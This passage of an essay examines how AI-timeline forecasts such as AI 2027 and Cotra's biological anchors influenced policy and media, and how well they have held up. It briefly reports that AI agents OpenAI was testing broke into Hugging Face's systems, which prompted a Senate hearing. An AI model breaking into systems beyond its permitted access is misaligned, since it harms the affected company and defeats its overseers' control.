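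This makes it likely that the report had some influence on the constitution, but the evidence is circumstantial. Anthropic doesn't credit Forethought for the rule, and the idea behind it goes back at least to the sixteenth century, when the French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued that tyrants lose their power when people stop obeying them. Anthropic's staff could have applied this idea to AI without reading the report.

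The constitution also may not cover the military systems that most worried Davidson and his co-authors. It applies to Anthropic's general-access models but not to all of its specialised ones. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* notes that Anthropic told *TIME* that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". The coups report had also recommended rules in government contracts, partly because an army of obedient machines is the most direct route to a coup.

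Forethought's influence is less visible at OpenAI. The company revised its Model Spec, its equivalent of the constitution, in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the "red line" principles unchanged. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* links the revision to scrutiny of OpenAI after its AI agents broke into another company's systems.

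### Biological anchors at Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy commissioned Cotra's biological anchors report for its own use, so the report went directly to a decision-maker. A funder needs some view of timelines to plan its spending. If transformative AI is 30 years away, the funder can pay for students to train as researchers and save some money for later, but if transformative AI is five years away, those students may finish too late to help.

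In 2021, Karnofsky published estimates that drew partly on Cotra's draft from the year before. He gave transformative AI more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about a 50% chance by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These estimates spread to other forecasters. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its members' views, Lifland's timelines in 2021 were roughly the same as Karnofsky's. Lifland thought people in AI safety tended to favour short timelines, so he didn't simply adopt the earliest dates he heard.

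Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority several years before Cotra's report, so the report can't explain why it started funding work on AI risk. There is also little sign that the report changed Karnofsky's estimate for the near future. In 2016 he put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, almost the same as his later estimate for 2036. Cotra's report did give him a much more detailed argument and a way to make estimates for later dates.

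Cotra's work later brought her to politicians' attention too. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reported that she would brief senators alongside Geoffrey Hinton and the physicist Max Tegmark. The 2020 report was long out of date by then, so the invitation is better evidence of her reputation than of continued use of the report's numbers.

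### The vice-president's reading

On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* published columnist Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo about *AI 2027*. Later that month Douthat interviewed JD Vance, the US vice-president, in Rome. Vance listed some worries about AI, including a world in which nobody's bank account is secure, then said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". He added that he hadn't listened to the podcast. Mowshowitz quotes the exchange in *AI #117* and takes the paper to be *AI 2027*.

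Mowshowitz is very probably right. Vance named neither the paper nor its author, but he and Douthat were talking about the dangers of AI, and Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo only days before. Because Vance volunteered the information, his remark is unusually good evidence that a scenario without peer review had reached the top of a government.

The interview is much weaker evidence that *AI 2027* changed Vance's mind. Earlier in the interview, he predicted a relatively slow pace of change and said truck drivers might end up with better hours and higher wages. In *AI 2027*, machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029. He had either rejected that part of the forecast or not taken it as a serious prediction.

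Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans might then be "enslaved" to Chinese AI. A race with China also drives the disaster in *AI 2027*, but American politicians had worried about losing such a race for years. Mowshowitz was encouraged that Vance seemed open to a pause if China joined in, though Vance didn't commit to anything. The interview doesn't show whether reading *AI 2027* affected his answer.

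### Kokotajlo's Senate testimony

Sixteen months later, Kokotajlo gave his forecast to senators in person. The hearing on 30 September 2026 was mainly about an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, and roughly 700 of them took part in the break-in. The incident gave senators a reason to listen to people who had been warning about uncontrolled AI.

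Kokotajlo introduced himself as a former OpenAI employee whose job had included forecasting the future of AI. In the transcript of his opening statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, he gave about a 50% chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. If they did, he said, people would be like the board of directors of a company staffed entirely by AI, relying on the AI to explain what was going on.

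He recommended that the government require much more openness from AI companies, because METR had been able to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had spent only six days there. He also recommended that it make companies reduce the share of their computing power that they use to speed up AI research. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each used about half of their computing power for this, and suggested 10% as an example of a lower share.

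Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that China would not slow down if America did. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents run out of control. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* that several senators supported more public reporting of incidents, but credits that proposal to Chris Painter of METR, who also testified. Kokotajlo's separate effect is therefore impossible to measure.

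Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, wanted to make companies pay for damage caused by agents they had designed recklessly, a proposal a senator could support without believing any forecast of superhuman AI. He had outlined his bill in a newspaper article the day before, so Kokotajlo's testimony can't have prompted it. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he said he didn't know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and criticised "all of this talk about the end of the world".

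The Senate hearing ended without agreement on what to do next. Six weeks later, the AI Futures Project published a new forecast in which Kokotajlo expected automated AI research in 2027, but the Senate's record still contains the older estimate. Kokotajlo had meanwhile called for more openness and slower development at a New York City Council hearing, as dpa-AFX's *AI Researchers Warn Of Catastrophic Risks During New York City Council Hearing* (2026) reports.

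### Official reports and laws

The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, cites work that research groups published on their own websites. The January 2025 edition, for example, used an Epoch AI report on whether companies could keep increasing the computing power they use for training until 2030. The citation shows that the edition's writers found Epoch's analysis useful, but not that any government changed a policy because of it.

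Forethought says that its researchers also contributed to the International AI Safety Report. Independent experts wrote the report, with advice from a panel nominated by governments and international organisations. Forethought describes the authors as more than 100 representatives of 33 countries and intergovernmental bodies, which makes the contribution sound closer to government than it was.

Influence on laws is harder to trace because legislators seldom name in the text whose analysis persuaded them. Under the European Union's AI Act, for instance, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Researchers had discussed such thresholds before the law passed, but none of them are credited in the Act. To find out who influenced it, someone would need to see drafts or emails, or interview the negotiators.

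Politicians also repeat timelines without giving a source. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 but now expected it in 2026. That was earlier than Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts, although the two milestones may not be the same. Politicians hear forecasts from the heads of AI companies too, so a short timeline in a speech doesn't necessarily mean that anyone in government reads forecasting newsletters.

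### Podcasts and newspapers

Podcasts let forecasters explain their reasoning at length to different audiences. Kokotajlo has appeared more than once on a Lawfare podcast about law and policy, discussing both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Davidson discussed coups for a more technical audience on AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Newspapers reach many more people but have much less room to explain uncertainty, especially in headlines.

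When *AI 2027* came out, Scott Alexander subtitled his blog post about it "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". He explained that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 and described the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. Six weeks later, the *New York Times* headlined its interview "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", presenting the scenario as a forecast for a particular year. The transcript, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, opens with Douthat asking when Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, would be fully operational.

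The AI Futures Project objected to how newspapers compared its old and new dates in January 2026. It also complained that the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that its forecasters were once confident about 2027. They never were, and they had said so several times in *AI 2027*. But the group admitted that the comparison was tricky, because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently.

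The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* got individual facts right but was still misleading. It correctly described 2027 as the year the group had thought most likely. It then gave 2034, a date from Lifland's settings on the model's website, as the new date for superintelligence and reported a delay of about three years. But *AI 2027* has superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027, so by the article's own dates the delay would be more than six years.

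The *Independent* quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published", but a few paragraphs later it still measured the delay from 2027.

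## How the forecasts have fared

*AI 2027* forecasts a superhuman coder in March 2027, and most other timelines name later years, so nobody can yet say which dates are right. But readers can already check what many forecasts imply about the years before the predicted event.

### Scoring a forecast before its date

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI", able to match Nobel prizewinners in most disciplines, in late 2026 or early 2027. Later that year Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, put the chance of this at about 6%. He also compressed the events of *AI 2027* into 60% of the time to work out what would have to happen first if Anthropic was right. On that schedule, AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast by March 2026, almost three times by June and five times by September. By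 December it would do virtually all research engineering itself.

Anthropic's staff have reported bigger speed-ups than that. In the April 2026 survey that Lifland and colleagues used for their uplift model, staff reported a fourfold speed-up, and by October they were estimating up to 12-fold, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The October figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Staff also told METR that AI was mostly assisting people, whereas on Greenblatt's schedule it should have been about to replace them. Progress therefore looks ahead of Anthropic's forecast on one intermediate prediction and behind it on another.

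Greenblatt's main argument against Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 relied on METR's long-run trend, which implied that AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in early 2026 Claude Mythos Preview could already complete four-hour tasks at that rate. Progress was therefore most of a year ahead of the trend, but that doesn't mean powerful AI will arrive by early 2027.

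Intermediate predictions are least useful when both sides expected the same thing. Ege Erdil, who thinks human-level AI is decades away, disagrees with Lifland largely about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards it, so another year of rising scores can't settle the question.

A scenario can also be checked for pace, because it dates every step. If the first ten months of the story take twelve and a half months in reality, events are moving at 80% of the predicted pace, and a forecaster can lengthen the rest of the timeline by a quarter to match. This assumes the delay stays proportional. In a scenario where AI speeds up its own development, a small early delay could lead to much longer delays later.

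Forecasters who give probabilities can also be checked for calibration, which means that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen. Testing this takes many independent questions, but the outcomes of AI questions tend to be correlated, because one unusually good model can raise the scores on ten benchmarks at once. Forecasters who are well calibrated one year ahead also may not be well calibrated ten years ahead.

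### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" in August 2021, and the last year it covers is almost over. The best-known assessment is by Scott Alexander, who was working with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027* at the time and so wasn't independent. In April 2025 he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that a reader who didn't check the date could take the post for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since.

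*AI 2027* credits Kokotajlo's post with predicting models that reason step by step before they answer, heavier spending on computing power to run models, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports.

Alexander lists three misses in Kokotajlo's forecasts. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to first beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025. Both happened in late 2022, at least a year and a half earlier than forecast. The chip controls count as a miss only if one grades the date as well as the event. He also predicted a rise in AI propaganda, which had not appeared.

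The propaganda prediction still looked wrong in 2026, when Second Thoughts, a newsletter about AI, quoted one of the *AI 2027* authors as saying that AI propaganda had been less effective than feared. Alexander also dates the post two years before ChatGPT, but the gap was about 15 months, so he makes the post look slightly more impressive than it was.

The post's record is still very good for a five-year forecast in a field that changed so much. But the post is a story, so it doesn't give each event a probability to score, and a grader has to choose which sentences count as predictions. In 2021, many other people also wrote about the future of AI, and readers mostly return to the posts that turned out well.

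### The grading of *AI 2027*

An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that everything the scenario had placed in August 2025 had more or less happened by the end of September. Progress forecast to take about five months had therefore taken about six, a little over 80% of the predicted pace. These were the easiest predictions to verify, according to the post.

The AI Futures Project has also graded its own predictions. One of its earlier estimates put progress at 65% of the predicted pace, but Second Thoughts objected that this average came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. Coding uplift, which drives the rest of the scenario, had reached only 17% of the prediction, and revenue had reached 80%. A reply under the article, apparently by one of the scenario's authors, said that revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

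In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to between 70% and 90% of the story's pace, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They wrote that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of that pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates fit a story in which the coder arrives about 20 months after publication, since 20 months become 27 at 75% and 33 at 60%.

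Lifland and his co-authors thought the chapter on early 2026, called "Coding Automation", had held up very well. The scenario had Chinese models about six months behind the best American ones, and the gap was about four months on a general index of AI ability. The chapter on mid-2026, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, did worse. They said they weren't experts on China but would probably have heard if this had happened.

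Their biggest error was on public salience, meaning how much ordinary people care about AI. They had expected it to rise, but the survey they used showed no increase. They felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered if they should have picked another measure. They may be right, but forecasters who miss a target have an incentive to doubt the measure. They had removed some older predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, so the August figure isn't strictly comparable with earlier ones.

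Naam thinks the scenario did far worse than this on the length of task that AI can manage. In internal company data, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would by now manage tasks lasting months, so Naam calculates that it overestimated real-world task length more than a hundredfold. He accepts that *AI 2027* used METR's scale and warned that real work might be harder.

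In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated a much smaller gap, with AI's time horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies a half to a third as long as on METR's tests. He also admitted that he had underestimated AI's time horizon on programming tasks that can be checked easily and with few resources. He had expected it to be about four times as long as on METR's tests, and it turned out to be about 20 times as long. With differences this large, a grader could make *AI 2027* look too cautious or far too optimistic by choosing different tasks.

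### How the medians moved

Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their forecast dates many times, and AI Futures Project has published a history of the changes. The table gives each man's median date for artificial general intelligence, which both now define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| When they forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
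| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The oldest figures are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2040, from which the project guesses a median of about 2070. Some early forecasts concerned slightly different events. In November 2020, for example, Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of passing a "point of no return" by 2030.

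The two men's forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart in April 2025, almost entirely because Lifland had changed his. In July 2022 he wrote that he and other forecasters had badly underestimated AI progress on two tests of mathematics and general knowledge. He later shortened his timeline further because of early versions of the *AI 2027* timelines model. Kokotajlo lengthened his from 2027 to 2028, partly because of the same work. Their convergence is weak evidence that either is right, because they were partly responding to each other.

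The 2026 updates are harder to fit into this table because their headline dates are for narrower milestones. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median for it was around 2030. By 10 November, both expected it in 2027. For AI that matches top experts at virtually everything, Lifland and colleagues gave chances of 35% to 65% before 2028. Anyone who gave 65% has a median before 2028, at least three years earlier than Kokotajlo's in January.

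### METR's report and the November update

They changed their minds mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Three METR researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Their main public evidence was an index combining a model's scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025 it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

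Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. The number fits METR's figures, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. On this measure, AI progress was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the same group had judged that progress was behind the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

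They then kept only the simulations in which AI had already sped up progress this much. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those simulations was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The February 2027 date comes from the few runs that matched METR's estimate, in a model that had just been badly wrong. The forecasters looked into why the model had failed but reached no firm conclusion.

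Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why the estimate is more surprising than "twice as fast" suggests. A model's abilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. If compute is growing no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work increases, it has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner at this speed, so Cotra's rough guess is that researchers now work ten times as fast. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated a twofold speed-up for coding.

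Outsiders can check only a small part of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Xataka's *Anthropic pidió frenar el desarrollo de la IA*, the redacted material included the breakdown of progress into computing power, data and algorithms, the forecasts for future models and the analysis of several bottlenecks. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for the 80% are also missing. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

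METR published a graph of the index, which includes three models that Anthropic hasn't released. A LessWrong user redrew it in several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026). The data also fit a single jump with the Mythos models, provided that progress then continued at 1.63 times the old rate. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one can argue for a jump without lasting acceleration using public models alone. The unreleased models make that argument very hard to sustain.

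Naam says much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with competitors, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. According to Infobae, METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is fairly good, but the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up rests mainly on METR's word, and the forecast for 2027 depends heavily on that claim.

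Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, moved strongly towards shorter timelines but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion. He thought the report showed that a lack of computing power for experiments does not yet stop extra research effort from helping much, though it still might later. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, asked why anyone had needed METR's report before believing what the companies were already saying. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

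### Surveys and expert panels

Before 2025 began, the forecasting site AI Digest invited people to predict how AI would do that year, and 421 took part. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, AI research tasks (1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
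| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well but effects on the world much less well. They made the same mistake about public concern as *AI 2027*. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for biological and similar weapons to "high", which it did. Their error on revenue is the most surprising, because half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

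People who expected such machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them by then, but the difference was small enough to be chance. So one year of results gave no reason to prefer short timelines to long ones. The survey also can't show whether newsletter writers beat the public, because AI Digest recruited most participants through its own newsletter and posts on X.

An earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament is a better comparison. In 2022 its superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and its AI experts gave 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025. Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which superforecasters and biology experts drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological work.

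Kokotajlo's 2021 post looks much better than those panels' forecasts. But Lifland, who also publishes informally, admitted in 2022 that he had underestimated the same kind of progress. On questions already settled, people who expected fast progress, many of whom write blogs, have usually forecast more accurately than people who expected slow progress. That isn't enough to show that blogs produce better forecasts than panels. Nobody has put the same long-range questions to a representative group of bloggers and a panel, then compared both sets of forecasts with what happened.

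The largest disagreements are about questions that remain open. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens before 2100. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

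The 20-year gap between those dates and the AI Futures Project's 2027 is not a fair measure of their disagreement. The 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher, which needs to be good only at AI research, and the panel answered months before METR's report. A closer comparison is Lifland's January median of 2035 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. That is still at least 12 years earlier than the panel's dates, and the gap would probably be wider if those dates allowed for the chance that such AI never arrives this century.

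### Frequent revisions

Forecasters should change their forecasts when evidence arrives, but they shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next change. Someone who expects to shorten a timeline next month already has a reason to shorten it today. Lifland's recorded median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total. If earlier and later moves had been equally likely, the chance of five earlier moves in a row would have been 1 in 32. He probably changed his mind too slowly in those years rather than too often.

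Kokotajlo's median forecast has moved back and forth since 2022. There is a rough test for whether such changes are too large. If a well-calibrated forecaster starts at 50%, the squares of all later changes in that probability should add up to 0.25, on average, by the time the answer is known. In late 2022 Kokotajlo gave about a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2027. If this had dropped to 20% by January 2026 and then returned to 50% in November, the two changes would contribute 0.09 each, or 0.18 together. That swing would be large but within the normal range, though a second one like it would be harder to reconcile with good calibration.

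The reasons for a revision matter as much as its size. The METR report was new evidence about the world, even if much of it is secret. Lifland's move from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025 was partly a response to mistakes in his own model, so the earlier date had never deserved as much confidence. Other revisions had weaker reasons. Lifland has forgotten exactly why his median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but he thinks it was at least partly because he had been spending a lot of time with people whose timelines were shorter.

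## Whether unreviewed forecasts should guide decisions

People have to act before anyone knows whether a forecast was right. Some have already changed careers, put off having children or altered how much they save because they expect advanced AI soon. titotal, who found several of the errors in the *AI 2027* timelines model, objected most to people basing life decisions on it.

### Whether to go to law school

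titotal thinks a model should have a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone acts on it, as physicists usually expect, and that the *AI 2027* model had neither. titotal's advice was to look for plans that would survive extreme uncertainty about AI, and to avoid any that would go badly wrong if the forecast did.

Lifland replied that everyone has to rely on some AI timeline. Law school costs a lot upfront and pays off over a career, so it is a worse choice if AI will soon do lawyers' work. Someone who enrols without thinking about AI is acting as if that is far off, while someone who avoids all major commitments because the future is uncertain is acting as if it may be close. Lifland would rather state the assumption as a number, model it, and adjust the result by judgement.

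Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose a student in 2025 would spend $300,000 on fees and lost earnings, and would lose all of it if AI replaced lawyers before graduation. Otherwise the degree would leave the student $200,000 better off overall. If *p* is the chance that AI arrives in time to ruin the plan, enrolling pays on average when

(1 − *p*) × 200,000 > *p* × 300,000

which is true when *p* is below 40%. At 10%, the figure Lifland used as an illustration, enrolling gains $150,000 on average.

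The simpler *AI 2027* method originally gave about a 55% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and about 30% after corrections. Suppose the student had used these figures as the chance of AI replacing lawyers, even though coding and law are different. Enrolling would lose $75,000 on average at 55% and gain $50,000 at 30%, so the errors in the model would have reversed the decision. Lifland didn't want people to use the raw output like this, and his own median was later than the model's, but a student who had only seen the model's graph might not have known that.

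titotal's advice about robust plans works quite well here. Suppose that the student can wait a year, which costs $30,000, and that there is some chance the year will settle when AI is coming. At 30%, knowing the answer in advance would raise the average gain from $50,000 to $140,000. At 55%, it would raise it from nothing, since the student would otherwise stay away, to $90,000. The information is worth $90,000 in both cases, so waiting is better than deciding now if there is more than a one-in-three chance of getting it. The student doesn't need to know which version of the model is right. At 10%, though, even certain knowledge would only just repay the cost of waiting. It therefore takes some rough probabilities to find out whether the cautious plan is a good one.

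The two sides would still choose differently when waiting has serious drawbacks. Someone who wants to influence AI law could take a junior job with a legislator now or spend six years on a PhD. The job is probably better if AI will transform the world by 2030, and the PhD is probably better if that will take until 2050. If a rough model predicted 2030, Lifland would lean somewhat more towards the job. titotal would give the model almost no weight and decide on other grounds.

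Those other grounds inevitably involve assumptions about timing. Lifland points out that "extreme uncertainty" could mean an equal chance of advanced AI arriving in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives a 0.3% chance that it arrives during a three-year law course. It could also mean giving some weight to the people at AI companies who expect it very soon, which gives a much higher figure. titotal is also confident that AI won't cause a runaway explosion by improving its own software, which would make short timelines less likely.

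Lifland argues more convincingly for using a number at all, but titotal is more convincing about how far to trust this one. A bad model can be worse than a guess if it makes people more confident without making them more accurate. The *AI 2027* team also compared its scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which armed forces find useful even though nobody can predict the war. That is a good reason to read the scenario and ask which plans would fail in it, but a much weaker reason to plan around its predicted date.

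### Extinction probabilities in public policy

A government has to justify its decisions to people who disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that it can't do this with current estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They are computer scientists at Princeton and published the argument in their newsletter, so it had not been peer reviewed either. They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, but they object to governments restricting what people may do based on a number that reasonable people can reject.

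Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest on personal judgement. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids by counting small impacts and applying some physics, but extinction by AI has no similar precedent and there is no comparable theory of AI. People's judgements vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave estimates close to zero.

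Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record on ordinary questions gives governments almost no reason to trust a forecaster on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that, under a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the better forecaster to have a 95% chance of scoring higher.

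This figure assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions. If both answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 questions would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Researchers could therefore detect the exaggeration with a large enough set of rare events, which Narayanan and Kapoor say is impossible. Their other objection, that someone who is good at judging the risk of floods or coups may be no good at judging the risk from AI, is harder to answer.

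New evidence may not bring forecasters' estimates of AI risk closer together soon. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, sceptical and worried forecasters spent many hours examining each other's arguments. Their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 were typically 22.7 percentage points apart. They looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds, but expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about 1.2 points.

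Defenders of forecasting say that probabilities still help. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately and work well alongside scenarios. This is a good argument for forecasting milestones such as benchmark scores, a practice Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the chance of extinction.

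The best reply came from a reader who commented under the essay that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why the policies shouldn't also do some good if the risk is high.

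Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that people who want to limit others' freedom must justify doing so. How strong that justification must be surely depends on what the policy costs. Suppose a reporting rule costs $10 billion and cuts the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. The rule is worth having if the chance without it is above 0.1%, which is lower than most of the experts' estimates for extinction alone. A ban that costs $10 trillion and halves the chance is worth having only if the chance is above 20%. A government considering the ban would need to know whether the risk is nearer 3% or 30%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can currently show that, but this gives much less reason to reject the reporting rule.

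### Academic criticism of the community's methods

Other critics have looked at the community that produces the forecasts. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024), Ahmed and colleagues asked how people worried about advanced AI build a community with its own ways of producing knowledge. They analysed web forums and careers advice, AI forecasting, safety research and prize competitions, and concluded that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other.

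To illustrate how the community sustains itself, Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence* and the forums, takes a job building language models, and keeps up with safety research through the same forums. People like this then carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and government. The description fits the way Forethought's research reached 80,000 Hours. But economists also have their own seminars, working papers and career paths, so a community can sustain itself this way and still be right. Ahmed and colleagues set out to explain how the community works, and assessing its accuracy would require different evidence.

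Critics make three charges that are easy to conflate: that these writers mostly cite each other, that numbers make their guesses look rigorous, and that the writers depend on a few funders.

David Thorstad (2023) writes in a blog post, *Epistemics (Part 1: Introduction)*, that unreviewed work often cites other unreviewed work by people with similar motives, which may give a false sense of consensus. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) report that two of Bostrom's papers on existential risk had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper that proposed a different approach had 24. The comparison is imperfect, as they acknowledge, because one of Bostrom's papers had been out for 16 years longer.

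Defenders can answer that people in any small field cite each other because few others write about the subject. They can also point out that critics get a hearing. LessWrong users heavily upvoted titotal's critique, and Open Philanthropy published Thorstad's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, which was 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. These examples are good evidence that the community doesn't ignore its critics, but they don't address the problem of reports that agree because they share the same evidence, as many reports on software progress do.

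Cremer and Kemp give the example of Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. Newspapers repeated the figure widely and often described it as the chance of extinction, although Ord also counted disasters that people would survive. Cremer and Kemp doubt that his method justifies the scientific credibility that most readers give a number. Beard and colleagues (2020) reviewed the available methods in *An analysis and evaluation of methods currently used to quantify the likelihood of existential hazards* and found that people in the field often relied on poor versions of a method when better ones existed. This is a serious criticism, but it is more a reason to improve the estimates than to give them up.

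The defenders answer that vague words hide disagreements, since "a serious risk" could mean 1% or 50%. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples supports this. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about technology because she thought there was only a 15% chance of AI doom. This bewildered experts, but without the number they would have taken her for an optimist in the ordinary sense.

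Economists have also surveyed inflation forecasts since the 1960s, and the practice is not considered disreputable. But official inflation figures come out every month, so everyone can see how wrong the forecasts were. Estimates about extinction are never corrected this way, so authors need to be much clearer about which of their numbers are guesses.

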